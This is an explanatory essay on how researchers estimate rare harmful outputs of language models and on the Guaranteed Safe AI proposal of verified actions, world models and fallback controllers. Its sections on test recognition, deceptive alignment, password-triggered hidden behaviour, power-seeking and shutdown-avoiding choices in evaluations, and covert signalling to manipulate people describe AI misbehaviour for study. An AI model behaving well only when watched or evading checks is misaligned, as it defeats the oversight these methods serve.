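A fault in driverless-taxi software can affect thousands of cars, but a fault in a language model, the kind of learned system behind a chatbot, can affect far more people. As Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), models in use process billions of requests a day, while safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in ten million. A test of 1,000 requests will almost certainly miss the problem, but if the model handles a billion requests a day, it will give about 100 dangerous answers daily.

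A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000, and the software draws one at random according to these probabilities. The same request can therefore get different answers. The usual formula gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the software discards unlikely tokens, every text has some chance of appearing, including every harmful one. That chance may be far too small to matter, so researchers have tried to estimate it.

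### Training a model to behave

A model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, some of which it should not imitate. Developers then use further training, known as alignment, to make its answers helpful and harmless.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second network learns to predict their choices and gives each new answer a score. Developers then repeatedly adjust the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable.

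Another method, constitutional AI, starts from written principles, for example that an answer shouldn't help anyone commit violence. A language model revises draft answers to fit the principles and judges which of two answers fits them better. Its judgments replace many of the human ones.

Developers also use adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which people or other programs look for requests that lead to harmful answers. The developers then train the model to answer those requests better.

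These are all heuristic methods. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, write that alignment makes unwanted outputs much rarer but can't rule them out. One reason is that nobody has a specification to prove anything against. The rule "Don't help anyone commit violence" is as imprecise as "never release a confidential record". Developers also train for a good average score on the requests they happened to collect, so a very rare request has little influence on the result. Red-teaming adds some rare requests, but Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that training against one way of finding them generally gives weak protection against others. KataGo's defenders had a similar problem with ring attacks.

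Good behaviour in training can also have more than one explanation. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment. He argues in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that penalties for bad behaviour may produce a model that merely avoids the penalties. Such a model would behave well wherever developers could catch it misbehaving, so its training record would look the same as that of a model that behaves well everywhere.

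### Counting harmful answers

The simplest way to measure how much harmful behavior remains after alignment is to send the model the same request many times and count the harmful answers. The Clopper-Pearson interval (1934) gives a confidence interval for the rate of harmful answers whatever the count, while the rule of three applies only when there are none.

Suppose a model gives 4 harmful answers in 10,000 tries. The 95% confidence interval for the true probability of a harmful answer runs from about 1 to 10 in 10,000. If the true probability were at the upper end, 4 or fewer harmful answers would turn up only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the lower end, 4 or more would turn up only 2.5% of the time. After n tries without a harmful answer, the lower end is zero and the upper end is about 3.7/n. The rule of three gives 3/n because it allows a 5% chance of error at the upper end alone,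 while this interval allows 2.5% at each end.

Nazeri and colleagues applied this to small open models, one request at a time. For a fixed request, the test samples are sure to come from the right distribution, because the researchers draw the answers themselves. The same was true of the noise in randomised smoothing.

The table covers four requests for help with something dangerous or illegal. Nazeri and colleagues tried each at ten combinations of settings that control how often the software picks less probable tokens. The last column gives the best lower limit from a second method.

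| Subject of the request | Model | Harm probability from sampling | Highest proven lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives, first wording | Phi-4 | 0 to about 25–28% | 3 in 100 trillion |
| Explosives, second wording | Llama 3.2 3B | 0 to about 4–5% | 6 in 10 million |
| Hacking | Llama 3.2 3B | 0 to about 9% | 4 in 100 million |
| Robbery | Llama 3.2 3B | 0 to about 9–12% | 1.3 in a million |

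Sampling found no harmful answers, so every interval starts at zero. The upper ends are high because each test was limited to 1,000 tokens, enough for between 11 and 95 answers. Lowering the upper end to one in a million would take 3.7 million answers, all of them harmless. A company could probably afford that for one request, but not for every request someone might send.

For the most serious harms, even a limit of one in a million is much too high. Suppose a company wants less than a 1% chance that its model will give a catastrophic answer over a year, and the model handles a billion requests a day. The probability per request must then be below about one in 36 trillion. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 110 trillion tests without a failure.

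### Proving that a model is dangerous

The lower limits in the table are based on exact probabilities, so they don't depend on a lucky sample. All the answers a model could give to one request form a tree. It splits into a branch for each possible first token, each of those splits again for the second token, and so on. The model gives the probability of each token at every split, so anyone who can run it can calculate the exact probability of a branch by multiplying the probabilities along its path.

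Suppose the first three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.05, and the answer is already harmful at that point. Nazeri and colleagues count an answer as harmful whatever follows the harmful part, so the whole branch counts, with a probability of 0.0001. If someone finds a second harmful branch with a probability of 0.00003, the chance of a harmful answer must be at least 0.00013. Unexamined branches can only add to this figure, so people can search for harmful branches by pure guesswork without affecting the proof. The branches and their probabilities also serve as a certificate, because anyone with the model can check them.

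Nazeri and colleagues obtained a limit above zero in 38 of the 40 combinations of request and settings, although sampling had found no harmful outputs in any of them. Some of these limits are too small to matter. At the lowest, about 4 in 10^34, a model that had given a trillion answers a day since the Big Bang would almost certainly never have produced a harmful one. But a limit of one in a million is a concern if many people send similar requests.

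The proof also depends on what counts as harmful. In three of the four experiments, Nazeri and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained any term from a short list. One such answer stressed that hacking without consent is illegal, then named a common piece of networking software. The proven limits apply only to the listed terms, so someone still has to judge how dangerous the answers are.

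In practice, this method can prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. A few harmful branches are enough to set a lower limit on the risk, but setting an upper limit below one in a million requires checking harmless answers with a combined probability of more than 99.9999%. A single long answer adds very little to that total. If each token in a 128-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the answer has a probability of about 1.4 in a million, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^640 possible answers of that length.

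The ACAS Xu verifiers could cover every case because each linear formula held for infinitely many inputs at once, but nobody has a comparable method for checking a large language model's answers.

### Forecasting from the worst requests

Jones and colleagues measured the probability of a harmful answer to each request in a small test, because a request that gets a harmless answer once might get a harmful one on the next try. They then used these probabilities to try to estimate how high the probability would be for the worst request in a much larger set.

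They found a fairly regular pattern. Let p be the probability of a harmful answer to the worst of n requests. Each time n grows tenfold, −ln p shrinks by about the same factor. In this invented example the factor is one half:

| Number of requests | −ln p for the worst request | Probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

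A developer could measure the first two rows and calculate the others. An ordinary test of the 1,000 requests, with one answer to each, would probably find nothing harmful. But the developer would forecast that, among 100,000 requests, one will produce a harmful answer more than a third of the time.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect this pattern. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of curve, one of which leads to the rule in the table. Jones and colleagues fitted that curve to the ten worst requests in each test and extended it.

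To check the forecasts against known answers, they chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a language model write 100,000 requests about each. They made forecasts from sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 requests and compared them with what happened in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which takes only a single run of the model.

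The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. In forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, this rose to 86%. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests did worse and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. An underestimate may lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

Some of the errors were very large, though. The average was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. A developer could not tell which forecasts these were.

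Jones and colleagues also tried a more realistic measure on one model, drawing at least 100 answers to each request and checking whether any contained useful instructions. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment, they varied the standing instructions that a business might give a model, such as telling it to act as a medical assistant, and measured how often it chose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average. In the harder cases, where no instruction in the test set had made the bad option the more likely choice, they were off by 14 points.

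They found that the chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when no single request is likely to produce one, which would be easy to miss in ordinary testing. Someone who can send 100,000 different requests may get a harmful answer without finding a request that usually works.

These forecasts are heuristic, even though they produce numbers. A statistical bound holds for any model as long as the tests are a random sample, but a forecast also depends on the pattern continuing beyond the data. Suppose one request in ten million contains an odd phrase that always leads to a harmful answer. The worst ten requests out of 1,000 would provide no evidence of it, because the phrase is unrelated to what makes those ten requests likely to produce harmful answers. The experiments extended the pattern at most about a thousandfold. Jones and colleagues did not test a millionfold extension,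 from 1,000 requests to a billion, because it would take too many requests.

### Looking inside the model

Wu and Hilton tried to estimate much smaller probabilities from the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. They asked how often random text from a given source would make a particular token the model's top prediction. The sources included random English words and random pieces of computer code. Their models had one, two or four layers and were tiny compared with those behind chatbots.

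They picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find the true values, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each source. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

One group of methods used importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common and then corrects the estimate to compensate. Suppose we want to know how often ten fair dice all show a six. With dice loaded to show a six half the time, this happens once in 1,024 throws on average. Ten sixes are 3^10, or 59,049, times less likely with fair dice, so we divide by that number to get the correct probability, one in 60,466,176. A few thousand throws of the loaded dice are enough for a rough estimate, whereas fair dice would need many millions.

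The other group used the model's internal numbers. Its most successful method split the model's final internal state into two parts and treated them as independent. This let it combine the first part from one run with the second part from any other, so 65,536 runs gave about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. It then counted how many of these would produce the rare token.

Both groups of methods did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. In an online discussion of the paper, a contributor to ARC's programme called this "a negative result about our agenda", though not a conclusive one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) later proposed another method for the same range of probabilities, which splits the rare event into stages, as Webb and colleagues did for image classifiers.

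Wu and Hilton still think methods that use a model's internals are worth pursuing, because importance sampling has to find examples of the rare event, which may be impossible. A cryptographic hash function, for instance, turns any text into a string of 256 ones and zeros that looks random. Nobody can find a text that produces a chosen string, but it is easy to estimate that a random text has a one in 2^256 chance of doing so. If a model's harmful behaviour depended on a secret password, red-teaming would probably never find it, but analysing the parameters might reveal that the behaviour exists and provide an estimate of how often it would occur.

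The experiments tested a much simpler case. They covered only single output tokens, which a developer could simply block, whereas a harmful plan may extend over thousands. The tokens in each input were also random and independent of one another.

### Between a proof and a test

ARC wants to develop this second approach into a general theory. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu describe a kind of reasoning that resembles a proof but produces a best guess. Its main rule is that if we know only the probabilities of two events, we should treat them as independent until someone gives a reason not to.

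Suppose two programs check a model's answers, and each flags one answer in 1,000. We presume that the flags are independent, so we estimate that both programs flag the same answer once in a million answers. Then someone points out that both programs flag every answer written in a certain rare alphabet, and that one answer in 2,000 uses this alphabet. The estimate rises to slightly more than one in 2,000, about 500 times the original figure. The first estimate was reasonable given what we knew, but a new argument overturned it, which cannot happen to a valid proof.

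Mathematicians often reason like this about prime numbers. A random number below N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 2 below N, or roughly 5,200 below a million. Accounting for known connections between the two events, such as x + 2 being odd whenever x is, raises the estimate by about 30%. The true number is 8,169, and most of the remaining gap arises because smaller numbers are more often prime.

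The same reasoning wrongly predicts infinitely many pairs in which x and x + 1 are both prime. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. Christiano and colleagues point out that the calculated probability doesn't allow for such an oversight.

A formal version would need a program that takes a question and a set of arguments and returns a best estimate. It should respect proofs, ignore irrelevant arguments and presume independence unless something suggests a connection. Christiano and colleagues listed six such conditions and knew of no program that met them all. They also expect that even a good program would sometimes give a worse estimate when given an additional valid argument.

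### ARC's results so far

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* explains. For any type of network, ARC hopes to find an estimation method at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The method would work from the network's parameters and an explanation of their structure. This explanation could be as long as the parameter list and as unreadable to people. The method must never assume that the network behaves the same way on untested inputs as on tested ones.

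The potential gain is large. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing it once by sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate their probabilities separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them.

This example also shows how heavily the estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If a shared cause brings about all three once in a billion runs, the true probability is at least a billion times the estimate, and three million runs would probably show no sign of that cause. ARC's method would have to find it in the parameters.

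So far, its main success has been with networks whose parameters are random. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that estimates the average output of such a network without running it. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. For rare events, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30% of the true value, using the arithmetic needed for N samples. In practice, it often took longer than sampling because ARC had made no serious effort to optimise the programs.

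A network with random parameters hasn't learned anything, so it can't contain a harmful plan. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) regards such a network as a starting point, because every network has random parameters before training. ARC hopes to update the explanation as training changes the parameters, but it doesn't yet know how. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of very small trained networks. One of them has 432 parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in the filter for private data described earlier. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on most of the larger networks in *AlgZoo*, including the one with 432 parameters.

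*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a staff member at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of learned structure, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC has also spent little time on real data. A formula can describe random inputs, but someone has to measure how often people ask a model for help with homework. Even a perfect estimation method would need a program that recognises catastrophic outputs, and a more capable model might fool that program.

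Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations of trained networks exist, but puts the chance below even that finding one won't take much more computation than training the network. Overall, Christiano gives ARC a roughly 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Christiano also gives existing methods a 70 to 80% chance of continuing to work until AI is broadly superhuman, and sees ARC's work as a backup. A 10% chance may well justify the research, but nobody should rely on such estimates when deciding whether to release a model today.

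### Why test results may not carry over

Each of these estimates applies to a particular source of requests. Nazeri and colleagues used single requests, Jones and colleagues had a language model write theirs, and Wu and Hilton used random tokens. Real users write differently, and they keep finding new uses for a model.

If we could limit how much requests in use differ from those in tests, we could still use the failure rate in tests to limit the rate in use. Suppose no request is more than k times as likely in use as in the tests. Then the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in the tests, because each request that causes a failure contributes at most k times as much to it. With k = 1,000, a rate of one in a billion in the tests guarantees at most one in a million in use. This is a good reason to care about failure rates in tests that seem too small to matter.

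Nobody knows k for a real model, and a request that could never appear in the tests has no finite k. Users who want harmful answers make this worse, because once one of them finds a request that works, thousands of others can copy it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how attackers may adapt to a model.

Wu and Hilton suggest testing with a source of inputs so broad that it could produce any input the model might meet in use. Any catastrophic behaviour would then have a probability above zero, and a good enough estimation method could detect it. But the broader the source, the smaller the probabilities, and it is already difficult to estimate probabilities of one in a billion on tiny models with present methods. The definition of a catastrophe would also have to be strict enough that random inputs couldn't trigger it by accident.

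Some models can also distinguish a test from real use. The test inputs themselves may contain clues, such as an invented company, unusually tidy emails or a temptation that seems too convenient. If a model has learned to behave differently when it sees such clues, the test results may be accurate for inputs with them and badly wrong for inputs without them. More tests of the same kind would only make the misleading result look more certain.

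Christiano writes that AI systems are "already fully aware that they are being evaluated". In the worst case, a model would have a long-term goal of its own and behave well in every evaluation so that people kept using it. Further training would then reward the good behaviour in tests and leave the goal in place. Wu and Hilton call this deceptive alignment. None of the three presents it as established fact about any current model.

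Even if a model has no such goal, its ability to recognise tests makes improvements hard to interpret. Suppose a newer model misbehaves less often than an older one on the same test, but it also writes more often that it is being tested. It may be better aligned, better at recognising tests, or both, and the tester can't tell which from the number of failures alone.

More realistic tests would help. Jones and colleagues suggest using requests from a model's past use, or running a small trial with real users. This works fairly well for questions and answers, because the tester can read a harmful answer without anyone acting on it. It is harder when the model sends emails, spends money or changes software by itself, because a fully realistic test would let it do real damage. To prevent that, the tester has to make the test differ from real use, and the model may respond to the difference.

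## Guaranteed Safe AI: checking a machine's actions against a model of the world

One way around the problem of unrealistic tests is to rely less on knowing how a language model behaves. The model may propose any action, but the action goes ahead only if a separate program can prove that the consequences will be acceptable.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out the most developed plan of this kind in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that AI systems in dangerous roles should meet standards as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and that tests alone can't show that a system meets them. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and engineers needed a better theory of structures to bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

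The plan has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then tries to produce a certificate proving that, if the world model is right, an action will meet the specification, or at least that the chance of a violation is below a stated limit.

Bak and Tran used similar parts when they combined the ACAS Xu networks with equations of flight, but they also had to analyse what the networks would do. Dalrymple and colleagues instead want the verifier to approve each output before it takes effect. The system producing the outputs can then be any size and need not be readable, which avoids the main obstacle to proving anything about a large language model.

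### Weak and strong versions of each part

Each part can be more or less rigorous. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so level 4 in one column doesn't correspond to level 4 in another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No numerical guarantee |
| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can read | Human judges rate the system | Improvised tests |
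| 2 | Learned models of cause and effect, compared with models people wrote | Rules in plain language, interpreted by an unreadable AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully checked | Formal rules for a few simple properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Formal rules that use neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Automated search for failures from outside |
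| 5 | None, because the rules must hold in every possible world | Formal rules that an AI assembles from parts people have checked | Automated search that also uses the system's internals |
| 6 | – | Hand-written formal rules for safety as a whole | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want in every situation | The same, starting where failures seem likely |
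| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on how much remains unsearched |
| 9 | – | – | A sound upper limit on the chance of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Automated red-teaming of language models is at level 4 or 5, while a proof like those for ACAS Xu is at level 9. Level 10 matters less than it sounds, because a few hundred lines of code can check a long proof that nobody could read.

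Engineers can also mix levels within one system. They might describe a sensor very rigorously and use a much weaker model for the people around it.

### A heater with an untrusted controller

Suppose a dairy ripens cheese in a cool room. The cheese spoils above 15°C, but in the cold it only ripens more slowly. In winter, a learned controller sets the power of an electric heater every hour. It uses electricity prices, the weather and the delivery schedule, but nobody understands how. The dairy wants a less than 1% chance that the room exceeds 15°C during a ten-hour night.

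The engineers write a world model with four statements:

- The thermometer is wrong by at most 0.5°C.
- Each kilowatt of heating warms the room by at most 1.5°C in an hour.
- Everything else, such as an open door, warms it by at most 1°C in an hour.
- If the heater is off and a fan is blowing in winter air, the room doesn't get warmer.

They also estimate that the chance of any of these statements failing in a given hour is at most 1 in 2,000.

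One evening the thermometer reads 11°C and the controller proposes 1 kilowatt. The checker adds up the worst cases:

11 + 0.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 14

The room will stay below 15°C, so the proposal passes. If the controller had proposed 2 kilowatts, the total would have been 15.5, and the checker would have rejected the proposal, switched off the heater and started the fan. At a reading of 14.2°C, the checker would start the fan even if the controller proposed no heating, because 14.2 + 0.5 + 1 is more than 15.

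Each check looks only one hour ahead, but this is enough to cover the whole night. As long as an hour starts at no more than 15°C, the checker can always keep the room there by using the fan. The only remaining danger is that the world model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, an action plan with a proof in the model will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Here that is

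(1 − 1/2,000)^10 = 0.995

so the chance of spoiled cheese is at most 0.5% per night.

The proof holds whatever the controller proposes, so the dairy can retrain or replace the controller without redoing the proof. Waymo, by contrast, can't be sure how many of the miles driven before an update still count as evidence of safety.

The guarantee is weaker over a longer period. For a winter with 1,000 hours of heating, the same formula gives a limit of 39%. To lower that limit, the engineers would have to improve the world model and provide evidence for the improvement. By the rule of three, supporting even the figure of 1 in 2,000 takes 6,000 hours of measurements in which all four statements held. Those hours also have to resemble the hours in use, but an untrusted controller might switch the heater on and off in a pattern that no earlier controller used and that warms the room faster than anyone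 measured. The engineers should therefore measure the worst patterns they can find rather than typical ones.

### Sound overapproximation and the fallback controller

The dairy's world model gives a range of temperatures rather than a single prediction. If the four statements hold, the range always contains the true temperature. Computer scientists call this a sound overapproximation. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that such a model must be accurate but need not be exact. A forecast that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be perfectly accurate without giving the exact temperature.

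The model handles uncertainty in two ways. First, it assigns a probability to its statements failing. Second, it assigns no probability to how often someone opens the door, and the proof instead covers every case with up to 1°C of warming. This second treatment, called nondeterminism, is useful when nobody knows the probabilities or when an opponent might choose the worst case.

A cautious model can make the checker refuse safe actions. The 2 kilowatts that it refused might have warmed the room only to 13°C. If the engineers had allowed for 4°C of warming from other causes, the checker would have refused every proposal at 11°C, including no heating. That model would also be sound, but as useless as a hospital filter that withholds every document.

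The fan is an example of a fallback controller, a simpler and better understood system that takes over when the checker can't approve a proposal. Ammann describes a version called the black-box simplex architecture. The verifier only has to prove, a step or two ahead, that the fallback can still bring the system back to safety, not that the advanced controller will always be safe.

*Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents. A trusted verifier checks each proposed action. If it rejects one, a trusted component supplies a replacement, which the verifier also checks. The proof that every applied action is allowed doesn't depend on what proposes the actions, but it assumes that an acceptable replacement always exists.

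This assumption is easy to meet in a ripening room. It is harder to meet in a moving car, which, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, needs a backup that can bring it to a safe stop. It may be impossible to meet for an AI that has just sent a confidential email.

The plan also includes a run-time monitor, which compares what happens with what the world model allows. If the room warms by 3°C in an hour with the heater off, the model is wrong, and the monitor can switch to the fan before the cheese spoils. Ammann's own example is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, trained in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. Nobody has proved a limit on this approximation's error, but a monitor could detect when the real ball behaved differently and switch to a backup. Monitors like this help most when failures are gradual and visible.

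### Proofs about a model, not the world

Andrew Dickson, one of the critics Ammann replies to, objects that such proofs concern a model, not the world. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its onboard software, but they proved nothing about the physical landing, and a short circuit could still have made the computer fail. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in a Mars mission.

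Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model but replies that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that might be wrong. Guaranteed Safe AI at least requires people to write those beliefs down. An inspector who doubts the dairy's second statement can test it by running the heater at full power for an hour and checking a thermometer. The hospital's trust in its filter after 10,000 clean tests also rests on an assumption, but nobody has to write it down.

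This seems a good answer when the assumptions are few and physical. But writing down an assumption about how voters will react to a speech doesn't make it easier to check.

Dickson also argues that the proofs would need data nobody has. To predict how a new virus will affect a person, we might have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell. Getting the starting data would be just as hard. A multi-year project at Google to map about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

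Ammann replies that we need this much data only for exact predictions. The dairy doesn't have to know where every air molecule is. Similarly, to show that a virus can't infect people, Ammann suggests checking every protein it can make against every protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair would let the virus in. Each check involves only a patch of cell surface with a radius of about 100 nanometres. Like most overapproximations, the method would wrongly reject some safe cases, including some useful gene therapies.

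The reply answers the objection in principle, but Ammann concedes that the wider scheme is too hard for current technology. The reply also covers only one route to harm. Dickson notes that someone might insert a dangerous sequence directly into a person's DNA, so a sequence that fails to get into cells by itself isn't necessarily harmless.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, offers a simpler solution in a comment on Ammann's post. A board of experts draws up a list of safe DNA sequences, and the machine that makes DNA produces only those. A proof then has to show only that nobody can get the machine to make an unlisted sequence. It doesn't have to cover human biology, because the board judges which sequences are safe. The board can still make mistakes, so safety depends on its judgment as well as on the proof.

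Omohundro argues more generally that engineers can design systems so that proofs are possible, rather than having to verify the world as they find it. Chip designers do this when they follow rules that make circuits predictable. The dairy did it too when it gave the controller a single output, the power of one heater. If the controller had also been able to email the staff, four statements about warmth would not have been enough for a proof.

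### Can a useful model of an open-ended situation be sound?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop that produced the first draft of the proposal and was offered co-authorship. In another comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that sound approximations can be useful or that people will be able to verify non-trivial safety properties. Hatfield-Dodds also accuses the plan's supporters of using different systems to argue that it is feasible and that it is important. They argue for its feasibility in closed domains, where a few measurable quantities describe everything that matters, but base its importance on the most powerful AI systems, which people use for almost anything.

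Taken literally, the first claim is too strong. The dairy's model would be sound and useful if its measurements were right, and Bak and Tran proved a non-trivial property of a collision-avoidance system within a narrow range of speeds. But both examples come from closed domains, so they don't answer the second complaint.

Ammann largely concedes that complaint. The plan suits fields with solid science and without chaotic behaviour, such as the control of power grids and supply chains. It can handle large numbers of people whose actions average out, but not cases that depend on what one person does. Ammann doesn't consider it a promising way to make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally.

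The remaining disagreement is about how much the closed domains are worth. Ammann thinks many separate applications could add up to wide coverage, and that protecting water supplies, power grids and important software would make other AI systems less dangerous. Another commenter asked what share of economically valuable work would fit the plan, and we would need that figure to settle the disagreement. Hatfield-Dodds wants to see a demonstration first. Supporters reply that it is early to complain, since the proposal dates from 2024 and a British government programme is funding work on it.

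Competition is another difficulty. Omohundro argues that a powerful AI could solve any problem people want solved even if it accepted only formal problems and returned a proof with each solution. But most people who ask an AI for help don't have a formal problem. A company that sells an unchecked assistant may serve them better, and a checker doesn't protect anyone from an AI that runs without one.

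One of Hatfield-Dodds's objections does seem to have a good answer. Hatfield-Dodds writes that monitoring a system while it runs is an excellent idea, but would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. However, the guarantee holds only under a certain condition, and the monitor checks whether that condition is met.

### Harm elsewhere and harm to people's minds

Even with a good world model, someone has to write the specification. Suppose an AI writes a program that exchanges data with other computers, and we want to prove that it will cause no harm anywhere. The program might send an ordinary request that triggers an unknown bug in an old database on the other side of the world. To rule this out, the world model would need to include that database and every other system the request might reach. Forbidding the program to affect anything would avoid this problem, but would also prevent it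 from doing its job.

Replacing "harm" with something easier to measure doesn't help much. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that such a substitute may track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it once a capable system optimizes to satisfy it. For instance, if the dairy had several heaters and required only that the thermometer read below 15°C, a controller designed to speed up ripening might heat the corner farthest from the thermometer.

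Ammann proposes a more modest specification, which would list the states that a particular system must not enter without trying to capture everything people value. This works for a controller that can affect the world only through a heater, since engineers can trace where the heat goes. For an AI that can go online, someone would have to list the bad states of everything connected to the internet.

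Ammann wants the plan to cover AI systems that are too dangerous to talk to directly because they might exploit human psychology. In the last objection, a commenter asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of psychology, or specify that an AI won't exploit it.

One possible answer is to limit how much the AI can communicate. Suppose a problem has exactly one correct solution, and the AI must supply it with a proof that there is no other. The AI can then only give the answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. If there were 1,000 acceptable solutions, its choice among them could convey about 10 bits. Ammann suggests that limiting the number of bits might be enough when requiring a unique solution is impractical.

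By the same calculation, a free reply of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could convey up to about 1,660 bits. Nobody knows how many bits it takes to manipulate someone. Another commenter pointed out that an AI could also send signals through how long it takes to answer. The method may suit train scheduling, where a tie-breaking rule can make the best timetable unique, but comforting a grieving person has no single correct answer.

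Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people as nondeterministic, so that a proof must cover every way they might act within a stated set. The dairy did this when it allowed for someone opening the door at any time. This was easy because nothing the staff were likely to do with the door could warm the room by more than 1°C an hour. But a chatbot's user might do almost anything after reading a reply. If the stated set is wide enough to be sound, it will include someone who does something terrible after reading a harmless answer, and the verifier won't be able to approve any answer. If the set is narrower, its limits depend on somebody's judgment about psychology. Neither the fallback controller nor shorter time horizons help with this, so the objection still stands for open domains.

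### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some critics go further and argue that proofs of safety are mathematically impossible. They usually start from the halting problem. Suppose a program D could determine, for every program and input, whether the program would ever stop. Then we could write a program G that takes any program's code and uses D to check whether that program stops when given its own code as input. If D outputs yes, G runs forever. If D outputs no, G stops. When G is given its own code, D's output is wrong either way, so D can't exist.

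Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every property that depends only on a program's results and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof. Suppose that a program that never returns anything lacks the property, and let q be a program that has it. For any program M and input w, we can write a new program that first runs M on w and, if M stops, behaves like q. The new program has the property if and only if M stops, so a procedure that could recognise the property in every program would solve the halting problem. If a program that never returns anything has the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.

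*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if no such number exists, which is Goldbach's conjecture. There are no exceptions up to 4 × 10^18, so the program would pass any practical test, but certifying it as safe would require proving the conjecture, which is still an open problem.

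We can still prove that a particular program is safe. For example, a one-line proof shows that a program is safe if it contains no instruction for the forbidden action and can't acquire one. Rice's theorem applies to a procedure that has to judge every program correctly, but a designer needs only one program that does the job and has a proof. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) show that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, then argue for building models from operations already proved to be aligned. Their proposal is close to Omohundro's advice to design for verification, and it still requires a specification of "aligned".

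The dairy's checker avoids the problem differently, because it never evaluates the controller's program. If that program contained a hidden search for exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture and commanded full power when it found one, the checker would block the command without using any facts about prime numbers.

The problem returns when the proposed action is itself a program, as it often is for AI agents that write code. Pérez-Acle studies a gatekeeper that has to decide from the code alone whether to run it. If safety only means never performing a forbidden action, watching the program will eventually expose any violation. But for any sound set of checkable rules, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the rules can't approve. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. Because the rules are sound,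 no such certificate exists, so the program searches forever and never performs the action.

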